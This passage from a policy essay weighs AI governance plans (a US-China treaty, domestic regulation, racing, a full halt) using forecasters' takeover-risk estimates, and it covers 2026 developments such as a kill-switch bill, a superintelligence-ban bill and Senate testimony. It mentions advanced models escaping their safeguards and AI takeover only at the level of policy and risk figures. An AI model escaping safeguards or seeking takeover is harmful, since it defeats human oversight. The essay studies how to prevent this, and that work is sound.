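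These measures would bring about something like Plan C+, but they would also give the United States auditors and experience that a treaty could use. If domestic regulation has a one in four chance of growing into Plan A, then on Lifland's figures, moving a point of probability from D to C+ is worth 0.20 for the regulation itself and 0.07 for the chance of a treaty. The total, 0.27, is more than half of what a point for Plan A is worth, and Congress could pass the regulation without China's agreement.

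The August post is also more hopeful about acting alone than Lifland's table. In its example, which the team stress is only an illustration, going full speed carries a 75 per cent risk of takeover, and careful domestic regulation cuts that to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. On those figures, raising the chance of domestic regulation by one percentage point would lower the risk of takeover by 0.35 points. But the team estimate that China would catch up in only about a year if the United States halted, so domestic rules can provide a delay of about a year at most, while an international agreement might provide decades.

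All of these figures are guesses by people who designed one of the plans. Greenblatt came second out of 413 entries in a forecasting contest about AI in 2025, but nobody has a record of forecasting AI takeovers or treaties to prevent them. The team say their recommendation doesn't depend on the details of their estimates. It does depend on Plan C being much more dangerous than Plan A, and their co-authors disagree about that.

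### Soares and the way to a full halt

A plan can also be worth attempting because its failure would teach governments something, and Nate Soares sees some hope in a failed Plan A for this reason. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, Soares says the plan's weak point is the years in which people work with AI systems on alignment, when he expects them to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest finding would be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and he doubts that people in the middle of such a project would accept it.

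But he can imagine an especially competent and lucky humanity heeding the warning signs and switching to Plan S, the full halt, which he thinks "has a shot". Attempting Plan A might therefore save people who would die if humanity followed it to the end.

To see how much this matters to a pessimist, suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of safety is 1 per cent under Plan D, 5 per cent if governments follow Plan A to the end, and 50 per cent under Plan S. If an attempt at Plan A has a one in five chance of turning into Plan S, its overall chance of safety is 14 per cent, mostly because of the possible switch. A pessimist should then strongly prefer Plan A to racing under Plan D. She should still campaign directly for Plan S, unless her campaigning would raise the probability of an attempt at Plan A nearly four times as much as it would raise the probability of Plan S.

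Plan S might be less likely to succeed than Plan A. People would have to give up the benefits promised under Plan A, and the team doubt that a halt would last. But Plan S is simpler, and the team grant that well-meaning regulators without much expertise would find it harder to botch. A politician can explain "don't train anything more powerful" in one sentence, whereas under Plan A regulators would have to judge new research every year.

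Switching from Plan A to Plan S may also be harder than Soares's argument assumes. By the time researchers found that they couldn't solve alignment, Plan A would have led to many new data centres, and millions of households would depend on the dividend. Governments would have to give up further progress just as its benefits became obvious. Anyone who supports Plan A mainly as a way to reach Plan S should want governments to agree in advance on what evidence would make them stop.

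### What has moved the odds since July 2026

Within a month of publication, after the July attack on Hugging Face, Kokotajlo raised his probability for Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent and lowered his probability for Plan D from 30 to 20. Kevin Frazier gave these figures when he interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare on 3 August, and Kokotajlo did not dispute them. He also said that the AI companies' support for their employees' petition on pacing had encouraged him.

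Plan A got only three of the ten points that Plan D lost. If the other seven went to Plan C, the shift raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by about 2.5 points on Lifland's figures, and Plan A accounts for a little over half of that gain. An accident caused the shift, so neither the scenario nor any campaign deserves much credit for it. Advocates may still have influenced what people concluded from the accident, but that influence is harder to measure.

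Members of Congress responded to the same events with bills. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran about advanced models that escape their safeguards. By September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright. In *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, Mowshowitz wrote that it was suddenly "not so crazy to think such a thing might pass". Both bills start with American law, so they are more direct evidence about the chances of domestic regulation or a halt than of a treaty. Introducing a bill is also easy, and most bills never become law.

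On 30 September Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee. According to Hamamoto, he recommended much more transparency from the AI industry and asked companies to move computing power away from automating AI research. Neither recommendation depended on a deal with China. He cited estimates that the leading companies use about half of their computing power for AI research and development. Cutting this to about 10 per cent, he argued, would slow the race considerably, leave more computing power for customers and safety research, and lower prices.

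He told the senators that AI had about an even chance of automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. On that estimate, a deal that waits for the next president has about an even chance of coming too late. If a late start removed all of the plan's benefit, raising Plan A's probability by one point would add about 0.24 points of safety, only slightly more than the 0.20 from doing the same for domestic regulation that started in time. To start before 2029, regulation would need either the signature of President Trump, who has rejected slowing down, or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.
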